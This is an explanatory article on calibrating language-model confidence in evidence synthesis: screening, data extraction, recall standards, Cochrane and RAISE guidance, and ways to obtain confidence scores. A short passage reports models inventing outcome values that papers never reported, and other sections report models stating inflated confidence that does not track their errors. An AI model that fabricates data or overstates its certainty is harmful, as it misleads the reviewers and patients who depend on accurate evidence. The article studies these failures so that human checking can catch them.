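# Calibrating language model confidence and deciding which outputs people check in evidence synthesis

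## Screening, data extraction and why some outputs go to a person

A systematic review gathers all the research on one question, using a method the reviewers fix in advance, and combines the results. Doctors, guideline panels and government agencies rely on these reviews because a documented search leaves less room for cherry-picking than an expert's own choice of papers. The wider term for this work is evidence synthesis. In the last few years, review teams have begun to use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for parts of it, and many teams have a person check the outputs that the model seems least sure of. Picking those outputs is hard because a model's apparent confidence may not track its errors.

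### The steps of a review

A review starts with a broad search of bibliographic databases, which returns records, each usually a title and an abstract. Reviewers screen these in two rounds. In title and abstract screening, they drop the records that plainly fail the eligibility criteria, which are written rules about the patients, treatments and study designs that count. In full-text screening, they obtain the remaining papers and read them against the same rules. The number of records falls quickly. Sandner, Fontana and colleagues started with 280 records when they reviewed earlier work on screening with language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*. Two people working separately excluded 256 on title and abstract. The team could obtain 19 of the other 24 papers, and 12 met the criteria, but the team later dropped one because its numbers were inconsistent.

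The next step is data extraction, in which someone copies from each included paper the facts the review needs, such as who took part, what treatment they had and what happened to them. For a yes-or-no outcome like death, that means the number of participants and deaths in each group. For a measured outcome like blood pressure, it usually means an average and a standard deviation. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes health reviews and sets widely used standards for them, tells reviewers to record five things about every outcome, including the measuring instrument and the time point. A reviewer can copy a number correctly and still have the wrong result, for example if the number is from week four and the review needs the week eight result.

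Reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that the way the study was run pushed its result in one direction. This step takes the most judgment, since the rater often has to infer what the paper leaves out, and language models have performed worst on it. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, report about 80% accuracy for data extraction by a single model. For risk of bias, agreement with human raters was only 0.16 to 0.43 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They also cite a study with a 5.2% rate of false data, in which models made up outcome values that the papers did not report. Their literature search ended in May 2025, so these figures describe models of the GPT-4 generation, and current ones probably do better.

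People also make mistakes at all of these steps. The usual remedy is for two people to do the work separately and then compare results. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires this when deciding whether a study meets the criteria, but describes it as "desirable, but not mandatory" for the first pass through titles and abstracts. *Selection of studies*, a manual from JBI, another standard-setting body, asks for at least two reviewers at both stages, with disagreements resolved by consensus or a third person.

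The case for a second screener rests partly on a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, in which 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. If two screeners each missed 13% of relevant studies independently, and a record was kept whenever either one included it, the pair would miss just under 2%. Real pairs presumably do worse, because a vague abstract tends to mislead both screeners.

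Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, reasoning that editors, peer reviewers and readers rarely catch errors made at this stage. It cites one check that found extraction errors in 20 of 34 reviews, and a comparison in which two people extracting independently made fewer errors than one person extracting and a second verifying. The comparison is relevant to language models because a person who checks a model's output, like the verifier, sees an answer before forming one.

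### Few relevant records, and misses that nobody sees

Most records that reviewers screen are irrelevant. *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review* cites a count in which searches returned an average of 1,781 records, with a range from 27 to 92,020, and reviews included an average of 15 studies. It gives the yield as 2.94%, which is presumably an average of each review's own yield, since 15 out of 1,781 is closer to 0.8%. A later survey of 259 reviews, *Evaluating the relationship between citation set size, team size and screening methods*, found a median of 3,585 records to screen. The share of relevant records also varies a lot between reviews, from 1.6% to 27% in the eight drug reviews that Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) used as test data in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*.

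An invented example shows how this affects the usual measures of accuracy. Suppose a search returns 2,000 records, of which 60 are relevant, and a model sorts them as follows.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 54 | 194 | 248 |
| Model excludes | 6 | 1,746 | 1,752 |
| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all records that are relevant, here 60 of 2,000, or 3%. Recall, which medical papers often call sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the model keeps, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it excludes, here 1,746 of 1,940, also 90%. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant. It is only 22% (54 of 248) because there are so many irrelevant records that the 10% the model wrongly keeps, 194 records, outnumber the 54 relevant ones. Precision therefore depends heavily on prevalence.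 With the same recall and specificity, it would be 77% in a review where 27% of records are relevant and 13% in one where 1.6% are.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here because a model that excluded every record in the table would score 97%. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a benchmark in which one small model reached 96% accuracy on 4,496 records but found none of the 172 relevant ones. Another small model had a lower accuracy, 92%, but found 82 of them.

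The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If the model keeps an irrelevant record, someone reads the paper and discards it, which takes some time. But when the model excludes a relevant record, no later step in the review is designed to recover it. Madeyski and colleagues call the share of relevant records lost this way "lost evidence"; it equals one minus recall, or 10% in the table. Of the 1,752 exclusions, 1,746 (99.7%) are correct, so a colleague who spot-checked a hundred of them at random would most likely find nothing wrong.

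"Relevant" here means relevant according to the reference standard, the human decisions against which the model is scored. A record wrongly excluded at the abstract stage is not always a study that belonged in the final review. In two software-engineering reviews that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT wrongly excluded 16 and 35 records, but only 2 and 4 of these counted as lost evidence after full-text screening. The reviewers had presumably kept the others based on the abstract and dropped them after reading the paper.

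### From ranked lists to decisions

Software for screening is older than language models. By 2015 there was enough of it for a systematic review, *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews*, by O'Mara-Eves, Thomas and colleagues. Most of these tools ranked records for people to read, which Thomas, Ananiadou and colleagues call screening prioritisation in *Using text mining technologies can reduce screening workload in systematic reviews*. The manual for EPPI-Reviewer, a screening program from the EPPI-Centre in London, tells reviewers to start with a random selection of records, from which the program learns what the team is looking for. The program then shows the records most likely to be relevant first. Reviewers could read down the list and stop early, once they were no longer finding relevant records.

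The usual measure of benefit was the work saved at 95% recall. This is the share of the list still unread when the reviewer has found 95% of the relevant records, minus the 5% that would be left unread if the list were in random order. If the reviewer has to read the top 40% of the list to reach 95% recall, the work saved is 60% minus 5%, or 55%.

Sandner and colleagues note that language models can classify records from written criteria, with no training examples from the review at hand. A team can therefore have a decision on every record before anyone has screened one, and it can use the same model to extract data. Older tools could not work until people had labelled some records, so teams that used them always had a labelled sample. A team that uses a language model has to label records deliberately if it wants to know how well the model is doing.

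In *AI and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, Scotti, Gainey and colleagues found that, among 2,253 reviews, the share reporting any use of machine learning rose from 0.6% in 2018 to 12.8% in 2024. About 95% of that use was for screening.

### Letting the model decide the clear cases

A team could accept all of a model's decisions, including the errors, or check them all and save little time. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a middle option, routing, in which each answer gets a confidence score, answers above a cutoff go through automatically, and the rest go to a person. A flagged record or extracted item is one that goes to a person.

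Review teams already send some screening decisions to people. Gong and colleagues describe LARS-GPT, a system that excludes clearly irrelevant records and flags borderline ones for people, with recall above 0.9 and 40% less screening work. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a scoping review of research on student course evaluations, two models screened each abstract separately and a person handled the disagreements and borderline records. Madeyski and colleagues argue that records for which a model returns no usable decision should also go back to a person, and that evaluations should count them as kept.

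In screening, a person reads every kept record at the full-text stage anyway but may never check the excluded ones, so routing means choosing which exclusions to check. Suppose the team in the table has time to check 200 of its 1,752 exclusions. If it picks them at random, it can expect to recover fewer than one of the six lost studies. If it picks the 200 with the lowest model confidence and all six are among them, it recovers all six, and recall rises from 90% to 100%. The benefit depends on how well the confidence score identifies wrong exclusions.

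Asking the model to reconsider would be cheaper than asking a person. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha tried this with gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. When its first answer sounded unsure, which happened for 22% of records, they gave it extra information from a separate classifier and asked it to reconsider. It never changed a decision. They conclude that current models cannot resolve their own doubtful cases. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one small model and one style of prompt, but the result gives teams no reason to skip the human check.

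### Confidence in a decision and probability of relevance

In this literature, "confidence" can mean either the probability that the model's decision is correct or the probability that the record is relevant. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool for screening that uses the second meaning. The model gives every record an inclusion probability between 0 and 1, and a person confirms the threshold.

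When a model can only include or exclude a record, a decision made with confidence *c* implies a relevance probability of *c* for an inclusion and 1 − *c* for an exclusion. An exclusion at confidence 0.95 therefore implies a relevance probability of 0.05.

Excluding a record with 95% confidence can sound safer than it is. If the model's confidence is accurate, the record has a 5% chance of being relevant. In a review where 3% of records are relevant, that makes it more likely to be relevant than a record picked at random.

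Mixing up the two scales can also spoil an evaluation. Confident exclusions belong at the bottom of a list sorted by relevance probability, but they sit at the top, beside the confident inclusions, if the list is sorted by confidence in the decision. To measure ranking, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha converted the model's high, medium and low confidence ratings to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and their definition has no step that reverses the scale for exclusions. Their best average on that measure was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, even though the same set-up had a recall of 0.92. If the scale did stay unreversed, the low figure is weak evidence of how well the model ranks records by relevance.

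The conversion does not work for data extraction. A confidence of 0.7 that a trial had 48 participants leaves 0.3 for all other numbers combined, and does not indicate which of them is right if 48 is wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Scores of either kind can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the observed frequencies. For example, if confidence scores are well calibrated, nine in ten decisions given 0.9 are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank relevant records above irrelevant ones, or right decisions above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For relevance scores, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant record scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and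 guessing gives 0.5.

A model could rank the same 2,000 records perfectly and still be badly miscalibrated. If it gave each of the 60 relevant records a relevance probability of 0.30 and each of the others 0.20, its AUC would be 1, but every record at 0.30 would be relevant and none at 0.20 would be. A team that took these probabilities literally and excluded everything below 0.5 would lose all 60 relevant studies, while a cutoff of 0.25 would make no errors.

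If the model gives every record a score of 0.03, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because 3% of the records are relevant. But they are useless for deciding which records a person should check, because any cutoff sends either all of them or none. Grimbly (2026) gives the same warning about confidence in answers in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question has almost no calibration error, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

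The first fault is much easier to repair. With a labelled sample, the team can learn that 0.30 means 1 and 0.20 means 0, and relabel the scale. Relabelling keeps the records in the same order, so it cannot improve a poor ranking, as both Grimbly and Alves and Vermeersch point out.

Alves and Vermeersch found both faults in real scores. They had a small model answer questions, nearly all about a supplied passage, and compared several ways of scoring its confidence. The model's ratings of its own answers had one of the lowest average gaps between confidence and accuracy, 0.07, but ranked right answers above wrong ones hardly better than guessing. The ratings also took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers, which left few places to put a cutoff. A scorer they trained on the model's internal state had a much larger gap, 0.22, but ranked answers well, with an AUC of about 0.88, and allowed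 the largest share of answers to be automated at high accuracy targets. A study of one small model answering reading questions is weak evidence about screening abstracts, but it shows that choosing a score by calibration alone can lead to the wrong choice.

A team cannot tell from either property how many relevant studies it will lose. If the model in the table gave each of its 1,752 exclusions a confidence of 0.997, it would be almost perfectly calibrated on them but would still miss six of the 60 relevant studies.

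## Deciding in advance how many errors a review can accept

Whether a review can accept losing six of its 60 relevant studies depends on the review's purpose, and the team has to decide this before it chooses a cutoff. A performance standard is the recall or error rate that the model's work and the human checks must reach together, and the team chooses the cutoff to meet it. If the standard is 95% recall, the review can lose at most three of the 60 studies, so the cutoff must send at least three of the six wrong exclusions to someone who will catch them. A team that picks the cutoff first, for example by checking every exclusion with a confidence below 0.9, learns its recall only afterwards, if at all, and may be tempted to accept whatever it gets.

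Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, wrote in June 2026 that the field has not agreed on how well an AI tool should perform, or how certain a team should be of that performance. In *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (2026), Flemyng advises teams that set their own thresholds to do so in advance.

### What the official guidance requires

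In November 2025, Cochrane and JBI took a joint position on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews on social policy, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) says that review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They stay responsible for the result, keep AI under human oversight and report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. They should also consider who will use the review and how much risk of error in its conclusions is tolerable, and they may need to pilot the tool on their own review. The four organisations set no minimum recall, so teams that require 95% and 85% could both comply if each justified its choice.

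For details, the four organisations refer authors to RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a collection of three papers. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the group posted a first version in September 2024 and a three-paper version in summer 2025, and has updated it twice since. The latest edition that Cochrane cites, RAISE 2026, was released in March 2026 and sorts uses of AI into five categories.

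| Category | What the team may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, if it accounts for any limitations |
| Human verification required | Use the output after people have checked it, typically all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | Use the output if a test inside the review shows adequate performance, for example comparable to people |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Take ideas from the output, or add it to the established process without replacing anything |
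| Not acceptable for use | Nothing, because the output has such serious limitations |

Flemyng's summary for all tools built on generative models, including language models, is "proceed with mitigations". The team must either verify the outputs, by having people check whether they are correct, or validate the tool, by testing whether it performs well enough on the team's own review. Thomas and Hair put screening, data extraction and quality assessment under validation, and uses such as drafting text under verification.

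Setting an acceptable error rate in advance matters for teams that send only flagged records to a person. Verification typically means that someone reads the entire output, so checking the flagged records does not verify the rest. The team relies on validation for the records that nobody reads, and validation requires a standard to test against.

### The stopping limits in Cochrane's own study

Cochrane had to set numerical limits for deciding when to drop or add a tool in its CESAR study. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes the study, which compares human-only, partly automated and fully automated abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Cochrane picked two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and keeps five more in reserve. The design comes from adaptive platform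 trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which researchers could drop a failing treatment and add a new one without starting again. CESAR's researchers can do the same with tools, using the limits below, which Flemyng gave in June 2026.

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Or if the upper end of its 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: recall | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
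| Data extraction: recall | below 92% | below 97% |
| Data extraction: major errors | above 3% | above 2% |
| System Usability Scale score | below 57 | below 75 |

Suppose the reviews contain 50 relevant records and a tool finds 45 of them. Its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97% by the exact binomial method. The estimate is above 80% and the top of the interval is above 95%, so the tool is kept. If it finds only 40, the estimate of 80% is just high enough, but the interval runs from about 66% to 90%. The top is below 95%, so the tool is rejected. By the exact method, a tool must find at least 44 of the 50 records to be kept. At 44, the top of the interval is just above 95% by that method but just below it by the Wilson method, another common one, which would lead to the tool being rejected.

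A tool can stay in without having shown 95% recall. The one that found 45 of 50 could have a true recall of 80%. Flemyng calls the 95% limit a "non-inferiority margin", but an ordinary non-inferiority trial requires the pessimistic end of the interval to clear the margin, whereas this rule requires only the optimistic end to clear it. The rule is a sensible way to discard hopeless tools early, but it is weak when data are scarce. A tool that found 8 of 10 relevant records would stay, because the interval around 80% would reach up to about 97%. A tool that missed nothing would have to find 72 relevant records for the bottom of the interval to reach 95%, and 368 for it to reach 99%.

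Vendors have already begun to quote the limits as marks of quality. Oncoscope (2026), a company with its own AI review system, reported sensitivities of 93.86% to 99.58% on a conference poster and described its results as "far exceeding" CESAR's futility boundaries, the limits on the estimate. Sensitivities that high would be good by themselves, and exceeding a limit of 80% recall is not further evidence of quality.

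The extraction limits need more care because the published versions differ. Gartlehner's slides give recall limits of 90% and 98% and an upper limit of 2.5% for major errors, while Flemyng gives 92%, 97% and 2%. The study protocol has been public since April 2026, and a team that wants to use these limits should copy them from there. It should also check which end of the interval applies to errors, because the upper end is optimistic for recall but pessimistic for an error rate. Taken literally, the rule would remove a tool that made no major errors in 100 items, since the upper end of its interval would be 3.6%. The researchers presumably mean the lower end.

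The recall limits come from a survey of what people expect of AI in evidence synthesis. Gartlehner explains that the lower limit is the 25th percentile of the answers and the upper limit is the 75th. By this account, three-quarters of respondents expected more than 80% recall in screening, and three-quarters expected less than 95%. These expectations are more lenient than most published standards, but the difference may not mean much because, according to the survey's slides, ICASR's *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant and about the questions' distinction between high and low confidence in a result.

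### 95%, 99% or as good as people

Many researchers treat 95% recall as enough. Madeyski and colleagues mention one group that made it a minimum and another that proposed it as a target alongside precision of about 50%. However, Sandner and colleagues report that Cochrane requires 99% recall from a tool that replaces human screening. The 2021 paper they cite for this is about a classifier that recognises randomised trials, which is easier than judging whether a study meets all of a review's criteria. Sandner and colleagues reviewed 14 approaches to screening with language models and found that several had recall above 95%, but none reached 99% consistently. They searched for studies in June 2024, so the models were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones may well do better.

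The argument for 99% is that losses at screening go unnoticed and add to whatever the search missed. One reason to accept 95% instead is that the last few relevant records tend to be the hardest to find, so a team may have to read much of the pile to get them. Another is that people working alone do not reach 99% either. Both arguments seem right, and the choice depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. A scoping review, which maps existing research, can tolerate more missed records than a review that supports a drug guideline.

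In a review with fewer than 20 relevant studies, missing one takes recall below 95%, so meeting either standard means missing none. Reviews include about 15 studies on average, by the count cited earlier. The two standards can differ only in larger reviews or when recall is averaged over many reviews, and a tool that averages 95% may fall below 95% in the next review. Demonstrating 99% recall would take 368 relevant records, and few single reviews contain that many.

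Matching human reviewers is a more modest standard, and RAISE gives it as an example of adequate performance. How strict it is depends on which humans the tool has to match. Because a single screener misses 13% of relevant studies, a tool with 90% recall would improve on a rapid review with one screener but weaken a review with two. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, which avoids the problem because the human still reads everything.

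A team also needs enough data to show parity. *Establishing a Health CASCADE–Curated Open-Access Database to Consolidate Knowledge About Co-Creation* (2023) describes a database that researchers built with help from older screening software. In a quality check, they found that the process had missed 6 of 64 relevant papers, or 9%, which they accepted because a person working alone misses about 10%. With only 64 papers, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. A team also can't measure parity if it uses one set of human decisions as the reference standard, because those humans then score 100% by definition. It needs a separate human result to compare with the model's, and a better reference standard for both.

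### Putting a price on a lost study

A recall standard alone doesn't account for how much people have to read. A model that keeps every record has a recall of 100% but saves no work. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose specifying how much worse it is to lose a study than to include one unnecessarily, and building that ratio into the score.

They start from the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the model's include-or-exclude decisions and the correct ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing, however rare relevant records are. With TP for relevant records kept, FN for relevant records lost, FP for irrelevant records kept and TN for irrelevant records excluded, the formula is:

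MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The weighted version multiplies TP and FN by a weight *w* before applying the formula, so each relevant record counts as *w* records. In the benchmark mentioned earlier, one model found 47 relevant records, missed 125 and wrongly kept 82 irrelevant ones. Another found 82, missed 90 and wrongly kept 281. Both have an MCC of 0.29. With a weight of 10, their scores become 0.40 and 0.48, so the model that misses fewer relevant records scores higher even though it keeps more irrelevant ones.

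The measure used to choose a model can greatly affect how many relevant studies a review misses. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark of nine models on software-engineering reviews. In 55% of the reviews they could evaluate, the best model by the weighted measure differed from the best by the unweighted measure. In one review of 9,695 articles, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant studies, the model with the best Matthews correlation coefficient missed 43.9%, and the model with the best weighted score missed 5.8%.

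Madeyski and colleagues use a default weight of 10, but they would rather have teams ask the people who will use the review what the weight should be or, failing that, try several weights and see whether the ranking of models changes. They give two reasons for the default. First, missing a relevant study usually has greater consequences than reading an irrelevant one. Second, where the two measures disagreed, the preferred model changed at a median weight of about 2.7 and never above 6.4, so 10 is above every weight at which the preference changed. The second reason shows that the rankings in those data hardly depend on whether the weight is 7 or 10, but it does not show that missing a relevant study is ten times as bad as reading an irrelevant one. Another group they cite used a weight of 30.

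The weighted measure is also better for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough. The model that scored 0.48 had missed 52% of the relevant studies. In another of their examples, ChatGPT screened 134 records at two cutoffs. It missed 16 relevant records at the stricter cutoff and 14 at the looser one. The stricter cutoff still had the better weighted score, 0.33 against 0.20, because it correctly excluded 18 more irrelevant records. At both cutoffs, ChatGPT missed more than a fifth of the relevant records. A team could reasonably use the weighted score to choose among models that already meet a minimum recall. The cost ratio also implies a cutoff for individual records.

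### When some studies matter more than others

All of these standards count every study equally, but a meta-analysis, the statistical step that combines the results, gives more weight to studies with more precise results, which are usually the larger ones.

Suppose 20 trials test a drug for blood pressure. Nineteen have 100 participants each and find a reduction of 10 points, and one has 5,700 participants and finds a reduction of 2. If the reviewers weight the trials by size, the combined result is 4.0 points. If the model misses one of the small trials, recall is 95% and the result is 3.9. If it misses the large trial, recall is still 95%, but the result is 10. Both reviews meet the 95% standard, but the second reports a benefit two and a half times as large as the one found using all 20 trials.

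This example is extreme. Many reviewers use a random-effects model, which spreads the weight more evenly when results differ this much, and someone on the team would probably notice that a trial of 5,700 people was missing. A more realistic risk may be that the language model tends to miss one kind of study, such as trials with vague abstracts. If those trials also tend to have different results, missing even a few shifts the combined result in one direction, whereas losses unrelated to the results mostly reduce precision.

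Gartlehner writes in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that many people accept AI as long as it leaves a review's conclusions unchanged, but that no one has quantified the risk that it changes them. CESAR is meant to measure that risk by tracing how errors affect the meta-analyses and the reviewers' ratings of how certain the evidence is. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026. The limits for data extraction already take some account of harm, because they set a separate cap on major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects them. The screening limits don't distinguish major errors from other errors.

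Until better data are available, a team can add a rough check to the recall standard. Whenever people recover studies that the model excluded, the team can run the meta-analysis with and without those studies. If the conclusion changes, the standard was too lenient for this review, even if recall looked good.

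## Ways to obtain a confidence score from a language model

Once a team has set its performance standard, it needs a confidence score to which it can apply a cutoff. A model's decision to include or exclude a record is only a word, so the team has to get the score separately. It can read the probabilities the model assigned to that word, ask the model to write a number, run the same record several times, or train a separate classifier. Developers can also train the model to report more accurate numbers. These methods differ in cost and in the errors they miss.

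### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Interfaces that share these probabilities usually return their natural logarithms, called logprobs.

Suppose a team asks for a one-word decision and gets −2.81 for "include" and −0.105 for "exclude". Raising *e* to these powers gives probabilities of 0.06 and 0.90. The remaining 0.04 belongs to tokens that are not decisions, such as "The", so the team leaves it out and rescales the rest:

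relevance probability = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.90) = 0.0625

The model excludes this record with a confidence of 0.9375. If "Include" with a capital letter also has some probability, the team should add it to the probability of "include" before rescaling. Single-token labels, such as "yes" and "no", are easiest to use because the first token of a longer word can also be the start of a different word.

The score takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generative Large Language Models for Systematic Review Screening Automation*, tested it with open models of the Llama 2 generation. They showed each model a review's title and a record, asked whether the review should include the study, and kept the record if "yes" was at least as probable as "no". On a collection of 50 reviews, a small Llama 2 model found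 87% of the relevant records on average, while a larger version found only 41%. When they instead chose the cutoff for each review using the other reviews in the collection, the small model found 92% and the larger one 93%. The small model could then exclude 44% of all records and the larger one only 25%, because the larger model ranked records less well and moving the cutoff doesn't change the ranking.

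Their published formula subtracts the probability of "no" from that of "yes" but gives a score of zero to every record where "no" is more probable. All of those exclusions would be tied, so the score would not help a team choose which ones to check. The rescaled probability above keeps these exclusions in order.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. But training a model to be a helpful assistant can distort these probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the confidence scores ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude wrote down were usually better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers.

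### When the model reasons before it answers

Most current models write out their reasoning before they decide, so the probability of the decision depends on that reasoning. After a sentence like "the trial had no control group, so it fails the third criterion", the word "exclude" is almost certain to follow, even if the trial did have a control group. This probability mostly measures whether the decision fits the reasoning, and an error in the reasoning doesn't lower it.

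Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to exclude a record in seven runs out of ten and include it in the other three, and it gives its decision a probability of 0.99 each time. A single run yields a relevance probability of either 0.01 or 0.99. The team wants the average over the different lines of reasoning, which is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30. It can estimate that average only by running the model on the record several times.

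Many commercial interfaces no longer return token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers not to request them from GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol. For the earlier GPT-6 family, *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request them when reasoning is on. Of these earlier models, only those that can run without reasoning (GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) still offer the option. Screening software often makes the model answer in a fixed data format, which may also prevent it from getting the probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that they came back empty with such a format, even with reasoning off.

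Google added token probabilities to its Gemini interface for businesses in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. According to a reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, models numbered 3.X no longer return them, and this is intended. Another user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had been working began to fail from one day to the next, which would cause problems partway through a review. Anthropic offers a version of its interface that accepts code written for OpenAI's, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for token probabilities as "ignored" in that version.

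A team that wants these scores can download an open-weight model and run it itself, or use a commercial model with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off may not reduce recall. *TiAb Review Plugin* reports tests of GPT-5.6 with one prompt on one set of 1,993 records. The model found 92.9% of relevant records without reasoning and 91.4% with a medium amount, but its precision was lower without reasoning (49% against 64%).

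### A number the model writes

Any model can write a confidence score alongside its decision. *TiAb Review Plugin* prompts the model for an inclusion probability, reasons and supporting passages. Screening 16,645 records this way with Gemini 3.0 Flash cost about $23, and the probability takes up only a few tokens of each answer.

A model writes a confidence score the same way it writes any other text, and nothing forces the score to match the probability of the decision. People mostly write round numbers, so a model that learned from their text is more likely to write 0.9 or 0.95 than 0.87. Training on human ratings probably raises the scores, since raters tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

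Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that most confidences that models stated were between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Also in 2024, OpenAI asked models for a percentage confidence on the short factual questions of its SimpleQA test. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but accuracy was well below the stated figure. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, also found clustering when they asked a model to rate claims from 0 to 1. The model gave a small set of values, usually with one or two decimals.

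Tied confidence scores make it harder to choose which records to check. Suppose the model in the earlier example gives 40 of its 1,752 exclusions a confidence of 0.85 or less, 500 a confidence of 0.90, and the rest 0.95. A team with time for 200 checks would read the 40 and then have to pick 160 of the 500 at random. Emmenegger and colleagues break ties by adding or subtracting a random amount of up to 0.01. This lets a team set a cutoff that gives exactly 200 checks, but the choice among tied records is still random.

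Stated confidence can also rise without the answers getting better. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had open-weight models score papers out of 10 and state their confidence, then compared each score with the median score from human peer reviewers. Five models first judged 26,391 papers from the title, keywords and abstract, with stated confidence ranging from 0.5 to 1.0. When these five models and four reasoning models read full texts, stated confidence ranged from 0.7 to 1.0. The five models' average errors ranged from 2.7 to 3.5 points without the full text and from 2.5 to 3.4 with it. Llama 3.3 70B's average error rose from 2.8 to 3.4.

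The models mostly scored papers too high. On papers that people had rated 3 or lower, they were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points, and they were no less confident when their errors were large. Human reviewers typically disagree with each other by 1 to 1.5 points, which explains some of the error but not gaps this large. Judging a paper's quality is vaguer than checking it against eligibility criteria, so models may do better at screening. But reviews move from abstracts to full texts, and a cutoff chosen for abstracts may not work for full texts. A cutoff of 0.7 would flag some abstracts but almost no full texts.

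Akella and colleagues also used token probabilities to calculate perplexity for two of the reasoning models. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. The medians were 1.24 and 1.35, close to the minimum of 1, so the models generally assigned high probability to the tokens they wrote while giving the wrong scores. This is weak evidence about the models' confidence in the scores, because perplexity is averaged over the whole written review, most of which is routine wording.

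A stated number can also mean something different when the model changes. *TiAb Review Plugin* tested successive versions of Gemini Flash with the same prompt and a cutoff of 0.5. Version 3.0 found 96.1% of the relevant records and version 3.8 found 88.9%, each at its best settings. With a cutoff of 0.05, version 3.8 found 97.5%. A team that upgrades its model partway through a review therefore has to test its cutoff again.

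Models can also express confidence in words, through labels such as "high confidence" or hedging, but words are harder to turn into a cutoff.

### Running the same record several times

A team can also give the model the same record several times and count how often it makes each decision. If 7 of 10 runs exclude the record, the confidence in exclusion is 0.7. This method, called self-consistency, needs no access to token probabilities and, unlike a single run, takes account of different lines of reasoning.

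The cost grows with the number of runs, so ten runs would have raised the $23 bill mentioned above to about $230, which is still cheap compared with a person's time. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns only one answer per call, so ten runs require ten calls.

If the score is the share of ten runs that include a record, it can take only 11 values, and most records will probably get 0 or 1. Even when all ten runs exclude a record, the model could still include it in up to 26% of runs (the upper 95% confidence limit), so ten runs cannot distinguish a confidence of 0.99 from one of 0.85.

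More runs would fix that, but they would not reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Suppose a review covers randomised trials, and an abstract says that a computer-generated sequence allocated the patients but never uses the word "randomised". A model that doesn't recognise this as randomisation will probably make the same mistake in every run, and the decision to exclude the record will get the highest possible confidence score. Repeated sampling measures how much the model's answers vary, so it can flag an error only when the answers differ between runs. Different models may make different mistakes, which is the reason for comparing their decisions.

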